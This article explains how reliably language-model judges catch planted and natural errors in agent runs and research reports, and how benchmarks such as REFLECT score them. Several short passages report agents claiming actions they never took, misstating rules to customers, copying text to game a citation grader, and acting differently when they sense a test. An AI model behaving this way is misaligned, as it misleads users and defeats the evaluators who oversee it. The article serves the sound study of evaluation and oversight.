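# How reliably language-model judges detect different kinds of error in agent reasoning, tool use and research reports

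## What a language-model judge of agents does

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the work of another AI system by returning a score, a preference or a list of faults. Developers first used such judges on chatbot answers and now also use them on agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment function. Each agent run produces a trajectory, the record of the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A research agent also writes a report, a long final answer that usually has citations. Most published findings on which errors judges detect or miss concern models from 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which stronger models have since replaced.

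### One run and its errors

Suppose a user asks an agent how much a low-emission zone in Port Ellery, an invented city, reduced roadside nitrogen dioxide in its first year. The agent writes that it needs measurements from before and after the zone opened. It searches for the zone by name but finds nothing. It decides that the city's annual air-quality report is more likely to have the measurements, and searches for the 2023 edition. The tool returns a passage from the report, in which the average at monitors inside the zone fell from 40 micrograms per cubic metre in 2022 to 34 in 2023, while readings outside the zone fell by 2. The agent then writes a paragraph telling the user that roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 15%, but that levels outside the zone fell too, so the zone probably explains only part of the change. The paragraph cites the air-quality report.

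A judge can grade three things here, and each can go wrong separately.

| Part of the run | Sound version | Version with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | After the empty search, the agent changes its plan | The agent restates its goal and repeats the first search in other words |
| Tool use | The second search asks for the 2023 edition | The second search asks for the 2013 edition |
| Report | The paragraph mentions the monitors outside the zone | The paragraph credits the zone with the whole 15% |

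The wrong year probably makes the answer wrong, since the tool now returns figures from a decade earlier. The repeated search may not change the answer. If the agent finds the right edition on its third attempt, the user receives the same paragraph, word for word, as if it had found it on the first, and a judge that reads only that paragraph can't detect the repetition.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent, Fara, that was asked to put two products in a shopping cart and then remove one. Nine actions would have been enough. Fara took 13, partly because it ran the two product names together into garbled searches that returned nothing, but it still finished with the correct cart.

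Other errors of this kind matter more than wasted steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that scores agents mainly on whether they complete the task. The agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes included a violation, such as breaking a company rule, misstating the rule to the customer or claiming an action that the agent never took. These figures themselves depend on an LLM judge, because GPT-5 graded all the runs, including its own. The team did analyse 131 cases by hand, and this also revealed faults in the benchmark's task definitions. The range suggests that the problem is large, but it is not a precise estimate.

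### What the judge receives

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is any other material the evaluator supplies and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can base its verdict only on x, C and what it learned in training, so what the evaluator supplies limits which errors it can find.

Given only the Port Ellery paragraph, a judge can check that a drop from 40 to 34 is 15% and that the paragraph answers the question, but it cannot tell a faithful citation from an invented one. The full trajectory includes the search terms and the returned passage, so a judge that sees it can also detect the repeated search, the wrong year and the missing comparison. The full text of the source can provide further relevant facts. For example, the air-quality report might mention, pages away from the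 returned passage, that the city moved one of its monitors in 2023. The evaluator can also supply a correct reference, such as an expert's own answer.

A reference answer can greatly improve a judge's ability to catch errors, even when the judge could have worked out the answer unaided. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of chatbot answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though in many cases it copied the mistake from the answers it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the chatbot answers, then gave it that solution as the reference. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence about current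 failure rates, but they show that a model able to solve a problem can still fail to spot a wrong solution to it.

When an agent acts on the world, even a complete trajectory can fail to show whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide of January 2026, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight, for example, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. You et al. review newer judges that can gather such evidence themselves by querying the database, rerunning the code or opening the cited page. They compared judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains from these added abilities, but the benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, and gathering evidence may not improve scores on them.

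### Three ways to ask

A judge can score one run at a time (pointwise), compare two runs and name the better one or declare a tie (pairwise), or pick one run from a larger set (best-of-several). *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of research agents, matches pointwise scores to filtering and reward, pairwise comparisons to training on preferences, and best-of-several selection to choosing among finished attempts.

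Comparing every pair among n runs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 5 runs need 10 and 50 runs need 1,225, while pointwise judging needs only one score per run. But Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise scores may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and that they tend to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. Pointwise judging may therefore miss small errors. If the sound Port Ellery report and the one without the outside monitors both get 8 out of 10, the judge has in practice missed the error, whatever criticism it wrote alongside the score.

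### Four rates

When a judge's task is to flag faulty runs, four numbers describe the result. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run contains an error | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Run is clean | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of flawed runs that the judge flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that the judge flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
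- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 60 of 150, or 40%.
- Prevalence is the share of all runs that contain an error: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

Recall and the false-alarm rate should be read together, because a judge that flags every run has perfect recall. The difference between them, measured on matched flawed and clean versions of the same runs, is the judge's paired discrimination. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If half of the 1,000 runs contained errors and the judge kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag 300 flawed runs and 50 clean ones, and precision would rise from 40% to 86%. A team that tests its judge on runs where errors are unusually common can therefore expect many more false flags in ordinary use than the test suggested.

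Two judges can also be equally accurate but make different kinds of error. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, edited transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, so that 16 violated the grading rubric and 16 satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and raised one false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and raised four. Each was right on 26 of the 32 transcripts, about 81%. With so few transcripts, the difference in violations caught could be chance, but a user who mainly fears missed violations could not choose between judges on accuracy alone.

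### Why developers use judges, and for what

People can grade agents, and their grades remain the usual standard of comparison, but the volume of material makes grading difficult. In the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues examined, Mistral-Large-3 took an average of 27.6 turns to handle a single retail request, and an evaluation includes many such requests, each repeated several times. A research trajectory also includes the pages the agent retrieved, which a careful grader would have to read before approving a citation.

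Ordinary software is even cheaper than a judge model and works well when a task has a checkable result. A test suite can establish whether a code fix works, and an exact match can check the answer to a question about one company's quarterly revenue. Reports seldom have a result that can be checked this way. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the right answer changes as the underlying sources change. A good Port Ellery report could open with the 15% or with the comparison outside the zone, and no fixed string would match both. Anthropic advises combining several kinds of grader and frequently checking the model-based ones against expert judgment.

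The most visible use of the verdicts is in benchmark scores, including those of several leading tests for research agents. Developers also use them in checks before release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an automated audit in Anthropic's published assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, in which a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on a given trait. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or higher for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. A third use is selection, in which a system makes several attempts at a task and delivers the one the judge rates best.

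Training relies most heavily on the judge, because the judge's marks determine the agent's reward. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that gave each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item of a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. The reward was the weighted sum of these marks divided by the total of the positive weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with marks from 0 to 4. Suppose the Port Ellery rubric gives weight 2 to the before-and-after figures and weight 1 to the comparison outside the zone. A report that gives the figures but omits the comparison should earn 2/3. If the judge overlooks the omission, the report earns 1, and training pushes the agent towards leaving out such comparisons. Agents can also learn to exploit the grading. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text verbatim to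 raise a citation score, and they add rubric items during training to penalise such tricks.

### Validation by human preference

Trust in LLM judges rests largely on comparisons with human opinion, following a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and had six chatbots answer them. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same material. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. This was good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a human voter when ranking chatbots by how much people like them.

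Agreement with human votes is much weaker evidence that a judge detects errors. Agreement depends on how hard the pairs are. In the same study, it ranged from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so including many easy pairs in a test set raises the average. Rare errors have little effect on that average. If only 10 of 200 votes turn on a false citation, a judge that never checks citations can get all 10 wrong and still agree with people 95% of the time. People may also miss the false citation. If a voter and a judge both prefer a clear paragraph without checking its source, their shared oversight raises the agreement score. Votes between two final answers also can't reflect errors that don't appear in those answers, such as the repeated search.

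Human judgment "remains an important reference", according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and human labels can be far more specific than a vote. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators stepped through recordings of agents operating phones and noted whether the agents succeeded, caused side effects or repeated cycles of actions. Such labels can show what a judge missed, but only if the annotator caught it, and they take a lot of human time to produce. Wang and colleagues avoid relying on what annotators notice by inserting one known error into a screened run.

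## Choosing error types and building test cases

The types of error a researcher chooses to insert limit what the results can show. For example, a test that contains only false facts cannot show whether a judge notices a repeated search. *Time to REFLECT* introduced the REFLECT benchmark in May 2026. It covers 17 types of error in 472 pairs, each consisting of a clean run and a flawed copy that differs in one step of the trajectory or one passage of the report.

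### The error types in REFLECT

| Part graded | Error | Category | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Execution stagnation | Structure | The agent repeats earlier searches or fails to build on their results | 29 |
| Reasoning | Shallow reflection | Analysis | The agent summarises its results without spotting gaps or changing its plan | 40 |
| Reasoning | Evidence omission | Faithfulness | The agent leaves out relevant evidence that it has already collected | 36 |
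| Reasoning | Evidence fabrication | Faithfulness | The agent invents a citation, a finding or an author's position | 35 |
| **Reasoning total** | | | | **140** |
| Tool use | Wrong tool selection | Structure | The agent calls a tool that does not suit the user's need | 11 |
| Tool use | Constraint drop | Faithfulness | The call leaves out one of the user's conditions, such as a date range | 11 |
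| Tool use | Argument corruption | Faithfulness | The call has the right form but contains a wrong value, such as a wrong name or year | 28 |
| Tool use | Result irrelevance | Faithfulness | The tool returns content outside the scope of the call | 28 |
| Tool use | Wrong source citation | Groundedness | The response credits a claim to a retrieved source that does not support it | 28 |
| Tool use | Tool response hallucination | Groundedness | The response states a fact that no retrieved source contains | 26 |
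| **Tool-use total** | | | | **132** |
| Report | Incomplete coverage | Relevance | The report skips or barely treats a key part of the question | 28 |
| Report | Topical misalignment | Relevance | The report drifts away from the question | 30 |
| Report | Citation groundedness | Faithfulness | A citation is fake, has the wrong number or does not support its claim | 26 |
| Report | Evidence omission | Faithfulness | The report states an important conclusion without enough evidence | 28 |
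| Report | Fabrication | Faithfulness | The report presents something false or invented as fact | 29 |
| Report | Expression quality | Expression | The writing is awkward, repetitive, unclear or wordy | 30 |
| Report | Incoherence | Synthesis | The report contradicts itself, has gaps in its argument or lacks a clear order | 29 |
| **Report total** | | | | **200** |

Wang and colleagues drew these types from earlier work on agents and long answers. They then examined natural agent runs and sorted each failure into one of the types or a leftover group. They acknowledge that the list cannot cover every naturally occurring or field-specific failure.

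The category names change meaning from one part of the table to another. Under reasoning, "structure" means the agent keeps repeating its searches, but under tool use it means the agent picks the wrong tool. Tool-use "faithfulness" combines calls that drop a condition, calls that contain a wrong value and tools that return irrelevant material. Irrelevant material may not be the agent's fault, since a search engine can return useless pages for a good query. The error type "evidence omission" also changes meaning, from ignoring something the agent found in reasoning to making an unsupported claim in a report. Citing the wrong source for a claim counts as a groundedness error under tool use but as a faithfulness error under reports.

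Names for errors are even less consistent across benchmarks. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared benchmarks for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the evidence does not support. A statement that contradicts its source is a "Conflict" in one benchmark, a "Contradictory Hallucination" in another and an "Unwanted Intrinsic" error in a third. Belikova and Rykov found that these categories overlap but are not equivalent, because the tasks, evidence and annotation rules differ. So two judges' scores on "faithfulness" are comparable only if they come from the same part of the same benchmark.

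The categories also differ greatly in size. Tool-use structure has only 11 pairs, so each pair moves a judge's score by 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for tool-use faithfulness, which has 67 pairs.

### What a judge must read

Errors can also be sorted by the material a judge needs to decide whether they are present. The examples below again use the invented Port Ellery run.

| Material needed | REFLECT errors that usually belong here | Example |
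|---|---|---|
| One step or passage, with the user's question | Wrong tool, dropped condition, wrong value in a call, drift off topic, poor writing | The agent calls a flight-booking tool to look for air-quality data |
| Several steps, or the whole report | Repeated searches, shallow reflection, ignored evidence, missing coverage, incoherence | The agent repeats its first search in other words |
| The cited source or the tool's response | Wrong citation, invented finding, irrelevant result | The paragraph cites the air-quality report for a figure that the report does not contain |
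| Outside knowledge | Some false statements of fact | The paragraph says, without a citation, that diesel engines emit no nitrogen dioxide |

This grouping cuts across REFLECT's categories and directly affects what an evaluator should show the judge. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six open-weight judges on agents that read patients' records and place medical orders. In one planted error, the agent misreported a laboratory value. Judges that saw the agent's calls but not the system's responses had nothing to compare the value against. Showing them the responses raised their paired discrimination on this error by 0.64.

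Errors of the same REFLECT type can fall into different rows. If a report includes an invented study, a judge can look for the study among the retrieved sources. If it names the wrong chemical compound, a judge may need the source or knowledge of chemistry. A test builder who wants to know why a judge fails can therefore record both the error type of each case and the material the judge needs to detect the error.

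### Four ways to label a run

The most direct way to get labels is to have people review real runs. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs in which agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used websites to shop, post on forums or manage IT tasks. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. For each run, they judged separately whether the agent achieved its goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions. For example, an agent that buys the right product along with several others achieves its goal but causes a side effect.

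Asking separately about success, side effects and repetition revealed large differences in a judge's accuracy that a single success label would have hidden. No judge was right about more than 70% of the runs it called successful. One judge, built on GPT-4o mini, caught 71% of the runs that the experts had marked for side effects, but it flagged almost ten times as many runs as they had marked. It caught only 46% of the repetitive runs, but 79% of its repetition flags were right.

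Human annotators sometimes disagree. A second specialist reviewed GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time on whether the run succeeded. This is probably the easiest of the three questions to judge.

Labels are easiest to get when a program already scores the task, but Lù and colleagues found that the programs for their five sets of tasks approved only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one task, the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejects a full sentence that names the park. A researcher who tested a judge against this program would count the judge wrong for accepting that sentence.

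A grading program can also pass runs that contain errors. In Ghafouri's study, agents must look up a patient's laboratory result before placing certain orders. Ghafouri deleted this lookup from 38 runs, and the task's own grading program still passed all of them because the order itself was correct. A judge's agreement with a program is therefore good evidence of the judge's reliability only for the things that the program checks.

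REFLECT gets its labels from edits by a language model, which people then check. Wang and colleagues describe four stages:

1. They define the error types.
2. They choose runs by strong research agents, mainly DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and check that the step or passage they intend to change does not already contain the target error.
3. They give a language model the run, a definition of the error and the place to edit. The model must change only that place and keep the text fluent.
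4. Automatic filters remove pairs with no real change or with broken formatting. Two annotators then confirm that the flawed copy contains the error, that the clean run does not, and that the edit has caused no other major fault.

The annotators' agreement was 0.86 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is high, but the annotators had a fairly easy task because their screen named and defined the intended error and showed the changed words in colour. The figure measures whether two people agree that a highlighted change fits a definition, not how easily a person could find the change in a long report, so it can't be used as a human baseline for the judge's score.

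*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses no human checkers. It damages a reference run with nine mechanical edits, such as altering a value, inserting a made-up tool call or removing a step, and counts the undamaged run as better by definition. This is fast, but it works only if every edit makes the run worse. Removing the empty first search from the Port Ellery run, for example, would leave a shorter run with the same answer, which a sensible judge might prefer. KC also notes that the edits are deliberately crude and do not cover subtler faults such as soft factual errors.

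In a simulated environment, a researcher can plant an error by script and then let the software respond to it. Ghafouri began with 1,260 agent runs on medical-record tasks and kept only those that passed both the grading program and a stricter set of rules. Some tasks had no such run, so Ghafouri scripted the correct sequence of actions for them. This gave 193 clean runs. A program then made 416 flawed copies of these, with errors such as a wrong patient, a dose ten times too high, or an order that the agent claims to have placed but didn't. When an edit changed a request for information, Ghafouri sent the new request to a fresh copy of the records system and put the real response into the edited run.

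This replay avoids a mismatch that text editing can create. If an editor changes the Port Ellery search from the 2023 edition to the 2013 edition but leaves the later steps alone, as REFLECT's rules require, the agent appears to search for 2013 and then discuss figures from 2023. A judge could notice the mismatch without knowing which year was right. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a study of wrong values in tool calls, goes further than replaying one request. Its software intercepts the agent's first call, swaps one value (such as London for Manchester) and lets the agent continue from whatever the tool returns, so the later steps are the agent's own reaction to the error.

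Scripts can produce exact labels in large numbers. *trajectory-judge* (2026), for example, has 400 labelled runs from a simulated support desk. However, scripts cover a narrower range of tasks. A program can verify that an order contains the right dose, but it can't easily verify that a research report has left out an important point of view. The clean runs can also become artificial. In Ghafouri's study, a script rather than an agent produced 32 of the 34 clean runs with medication orders.

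### Three edits and their severity

Three of the published REFLECT edits show how much the difficulty and importance of planted errors can vary.

- **Citation numbers.** A report on investment describes a model that assumes the market portfolio is optimal, and cites source 6. The next sentence explains how the model calculates expected returns, and cites source 7. The edit swaps the two numbers and changes nothing else. A judge must open both sources to detect it, and so must the person who checks the label, because the swap would be harmless if each source happened to support both sentences.
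- **One letter in a chemical name.** A report on selenium in food says that spraying crops with selenate efficiently raises their selenium content. The edit changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. The new sentence reads just as well, so a judge needs either the source or specialist knowledge.
- **Verb agreement.** A report says that a system of equations "generally admits an infinite number of solutions". The edit changes "admits" to "admit". Anyone who reads the sentence carefully can see the slip, and the mathematics remains correct.

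Each of these counts as one pair, and a judge succeeds on a pair only if it scores the clean version strictly higher. That requirement may be wrong for the verb error. A careful human editor who gives a long report 8 out of 10 would probably still give it 8 with one verb ending wrong. Taking off a whole point would exaggerate the error and might rank the report below one with a serious factual error. A tie on this pair can mean either that the judge missed the verb error or that it noticed the error and rightly kept the score at 8.

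REFLECT's rubric scores reduce the problem somewhat because the benchmark averages the judge's ratings on several dimensions. With four dimensions, a one-point drop in one lowers the average by only 0.25. But one point out of five is still a large deduction for a one-letter error. A fairer test of a trivial slip is to ask the judge to list the faults and check whether the slip is included. A lower score is more reasonable to expect for the selenium compound or the swapped citations, since readers could act on a false statement or fail to find the evidence.

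Ghafouri rates the severity of each planted error on four levels of potential harm. A dose ten times too high is at the highest level, which includes permanent harm and death, and a dose ten times too low is one level below. Skipping a magnesium replacement is also at the highest level if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 milligrams per decilitre. Clinicians have not reviewed these rules. Only 12 errors are at the highest level, and nine of them are wrong doses, which judges generally find easy to detect. This may be why the judges did better on the most dangerous errors than on the rest. To separate the effect of severity from that of error type, a test would need mild and severe examples of each type.

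### Planted and natural errors

Researchers plant errors mainly because natural ones are scarce. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real reviews of machine-learning conference submissions and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of 1.7%. At a similar rate, experts would have to read about 1,700 documents to collect as many fabrications as REFLECT has in its reports. Natural errors also appear unpredictably and differ between models, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out, whereas a researcher who plants an error knows exactly where it is.

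A judge's success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Wang and colleagues publish natural failures alongside their edits in REFLECT, and comparing the two gives some support to this concern. Their natural example of poor expression is a report on Canada's policy towards autonomous weapons that starts well but later collapses into strings of words such as "autonomous" and "liberated", and wanders into natural disasters and programming languages. That report is also incoherent and off topic, while the planted example of poor expression is the verb "admit". For repeated searching, the natural example is an agent that repeatedly tries to open the same inaccessible paper through different websites, and the planted example is one search that returns to a physics experiment the agent had already covered.

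In these examples the planted errors are much harder to spot than natural ones, so a low score on them could make a judge look worse than it would be in use. Other natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones, because the agent's own account supports them, and for these a test with planted errors could make a judge look better than it would be. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted this. When an error is planted by editing one step, the rest of the run usually stays consistent with the truth, so the judge has more chances to notice the error.

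Several studies have tested how closely planted errors resemble real ones. *CORRECT* (2025) showed people an equal mix of planted and real failures from multi-agent systems. They mistook 47% of the planted failures for real ones and correctly recognised only 42% of the real ones, so they did no better than chance. *Aegis* (2025) used text embeddings to compare its 9,533 runs, which contain 14 kinds of planted error, with two collections of real failures, and found that its runs did not form a separate group. Both results suggest that careful planting leaves few obvious traces, but they don't establish that planted errors are as hard for a judge to detect as real ones.

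*HALLMARK* (2026) compared real and synthetic citation errors by title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine error types, but with only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, the tests could easily have missed a difference. *HALLMARK* calls whether synthetic errors are equivalent to real ones the central open question.

Simple errors allow a much stricter check of whether planted errors match real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a real mistake. It cut off each attempt just before the mistake and drew 10,000 planted errors for that point. Nearly all the real mistakes appeared word for word among the planted ones. This is strong evidence that the planted errors cover the real ones, but the method depends on the error being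 a short piece of arithmetic. A shallow reflection can take so many forms that exact matches would be very rare. Even with this close match, training on the planted errors failed to teach the models to correct themselves.

Planted errors can each resemble natural ones but still occur in the wrong proportions. Ghafouri planted 60 examples of each of six error types and fewer of the other two. Ghafouri then checked 587 unmodified runs that the grading program had approved, and the rules flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. A judge's average over the planted set is weak evidence of how well it would detect errors in approved runs like these.

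Results on radiology reports also differ between errors marked by experts and planted errors. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most judges counted too many errors in reports where experts had marked fewer than six, and too few where experts had marked more. In the test with planted errors, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. The two tests used different reports, so planting may not have caused the difference, but a researcher who ran only one test would have reached conclusions about the judges that depended on which test it was.

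Belikova and Rykov likewise warn that performance on synthetic errors may not transfer. They describe an intermediate method, in which the researcher sets up conditions that make a model likely to err and lets it make the mistake itself. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) takes a similar approach. It puts a false value into the passages that a model uses to answer a question, then gives judges the answer with the original passages. The model words the error itself, but GPT-5.4 decides whether the answer uses the false value, so the labels depend on that model's accuracy.

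### Whether the run reveals the fault

Some planted faults leave no evidence in the trajectory for a judge to find. For example, when an airline's booking tool confirms a flight change it never made, a judge reading the trajectory can see the contradiction only if the agent later looks up the reservation.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) measured how often such evidence appears. It planted four faults in the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench: a return date that is too early, a wrong payment type, a wrong product option and a reservation update that the tool confirms but does not make. It accepted a case only if the agent could have found contradicting evidence before using the false information. Agents built on five models produced 1,191 runs with these faults.

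Agents did not always find the evidence available to them. In He and colleagues' main analysis of the false confirmation, the agent relied on it in 101 of 141 runs. Contradicting evidence appeared in only 44 of those 101 runs, in 17 before the agent first used the false information and in 27 afterwards. The agent's habits made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while none of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30 runs contained it. A small change to the tools, removing a cue to read the reservation back, also reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none.

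These differences also affect the automated judge. He and colleagues supplied AgentRx, a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, with a description of what would contradict each fault. It identified 93% of the runs in which the agent relied on the fault after seeing the contradicting evidence, 90% of those in which the evidence came later, and 9% of those in which it never appeared. A single recall figure for all these runs would therefore depend heavily on which agent produced them. Test builders can avoid this by recording whether each run contains the evidence, or by giving the judge access to the database.

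### What pairing can and cannot correct

Even strong agents' runs contain faults that nobody planted, but Wang and colleagues argue that a "clean" run need not be perfect, because its flawed copy shares those faults. Suppose a run would deserve a score of q if it had no faults, its existing faults lower the score by c points, and the planted error lowers it by another d. The clean version then scores q − c, the flawed copy scores q − c − d, and the difference is d, however large c is.

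This is a good reason to prefer pairs to unmatched good and bad runs, which may differ in length, subject and other ways. The subtraction works less well on a coarse scale. If existing faults have already given a run the lowest score, another error cannot lower it, and if d is only half a point, rounding may remove it.

Pairing also can't cancel a flaw that the edit itself introduces. One REFLECT edit adds an invented Congressional Budget Office study to an agent's plan for explaining marginal tax rates. The editing model inserted it in the middle of the phrase "U.S. federal taxes", apparently because it treated the full stop after "U.S." as the end of a sentence. This left a broken sentence on either side of the insertion. A judge could mark the flawed copy down for bad writing without checking whether the study exists, and the benchmark would credit the judge with detecting a fabrication.

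Ghafouri's test checks for this kind of false credit with 60 extra copies that have harmless changes, such as reordered fields or a zero added at the end of a decimal. The judges' results changed little on these copies, which suggests that the judges were not just reacting to any edit. The check would be harder to apply to reports, where even a rewording meant to be neutral may make a passage slightly better or worse.

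Such controls cannot show that the planted errors are the ones that matter in practice, so some researchers build separate test sets. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical models of planning problems, has one set without errors, one with planted errors and a natural set with the errors 13 language models made on 484 problems. An output in the natural set can contain several errors that affect each other. Experts found it hard to assign these consistently to narrow types, so they labeled each output as a whole. The natural set is therefore more realistic but less informative about which errors a detector misses.

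## Scoring the judge: when a flag counts as detection

Researchers who plant an error know the right verdict in advance, but they must still decide what the judge has to do to earn credit. They could require it to score the clean run above the flawed copy, flag the flawed copy, point to the faulty step or name the type of error. A judge can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, and on some common measures it can earn credit without detecting anything.

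### Pair accuracy and ties

*Time to REFLECT* mainly reports pair accuracy. If a test has N pairs and S is the judge's score for a run, then

pair accuracy = (number of pairs in which S(clean) > S(flawed)) / N

Pair accuracy gives no credit for a tie or for a reversal, in which the flawed copy gets the higher score. Suppose one judge scores the clean run higher in 40 of 100 pairs, gives both the same score in 50 and reverses 10. Another scores the clean run higher in 40 and reverses the other 60. Both have a pair accuracy of 40%, but among the pairs each judge scores differently, the first is right on 80% and the second on 40%.

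Ties also lower the score a judge would get by guessing. If the planted error doesn't affect the scores, any difference between them is equally likely to favour either version. With a tie rate of t, the remaining 1 − t of the pairs split evenly, so the expected pair accuracy is (1 − t)/2. This is 50% for a judge that never ties, 25% for one that ties on half the pairs and 5% for one that ties on 90% of them.

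Ties are likely in REFLECT because the two versions of a run differ in only one step or passage, and the judge rates each dimension in whole numbers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, scored 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs, meaning it never scored the clean run higher. A judge that ignored the errors and tied on 90% of the pairs would still score the clean run higher in about 7 of the 140 by chance, and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of never doing so. Qwen3-32B therefore either tied on nearly every pair or consistently favoured the flawed copies. Ties are much more likely, since a judge would have to react to the errors to favour the copies containing them.

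*Time to REFLECT* does not report how many failures were ties and how many were reversals, but another test of the same model gives some idea. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. They reported agreement twice, once counting ties as wrong and once as right, so the shares of ties and reversals can be calculated.

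| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Reversal | Score with ties as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 1 to 5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, 1 to 10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 63.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

On the five-point scale, more than four-fifths of Qwen3-32B's failures were ties. Its tie rate was probably even higher on REFLECT, because the pairs there are much more alike than two separate chatbot answers.

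The last column gives a half-credit score, which is the pair accuracy plus half the tie rate. A judge that guesses scores 50% on this measure however often it ties. Moving InternLM2.5 20B to the ten-point scale doubled its pair accuracy but left its half-credit score close to 50%, because the finer scale had turned ties into guesses. Two judges in REFLECT could likewise differ in pair accuracy partly because one spreads its scores more widely.

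The best overall scores in REFLECT's main comparison are all below 55%, but how close they are to chance depends on how often the judge tied. The highest is GPT-5.3-Codex's 54.5% on tool use, or 72 of 132 pairs. If it never tied, it scored the flawed copy higher in the other 60 pairs and did little better than chance. If it tied on 40% of the pairs, a guessing judge with the same tie rate would have scored 30%, and GPT-5.3-Codex was right on 91% of the pairs it scored differently. Calling it unreliable is fair in both cases, because it failed to mark down the flawed copy in 60 pairs.

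A judge that gives two versions the same score may still be able to tell them apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, it tied 60% of the time. Its accuracy was 75% with ties excluded and 60.5% with ties given half credit. These figures imply an accuracy of about 31% if ties count as wrong. Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare the answers directly in the 3,662 tied pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer. It nearly always chose one, and was right 78.5% of the time.

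Ties and reversals also have different consequences. If a system uses the judge to choose between two attempts, a tie leaves the choice to chance, while a reversal selects the flawed one. In training, a tie does not discourage the error, and a reversal rewards it. *Ties Matter* (2023), on automatic evaluation metrics, treats each comparison as having three possible outcomes, a win for either item or a tie. It recommends measuring performance on ties separately from performance on rankings. REFLECT's scores would be much easier to interpret if they were broken down the same way.

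### Recall and paired discrimination

Many judges flag faulty runs instead of scoring them. A judge might have flagged some of the flawed runs even without the planted error. Paired discrimination removes these flags from its recall:

paired discrimination = share of flawed copies flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

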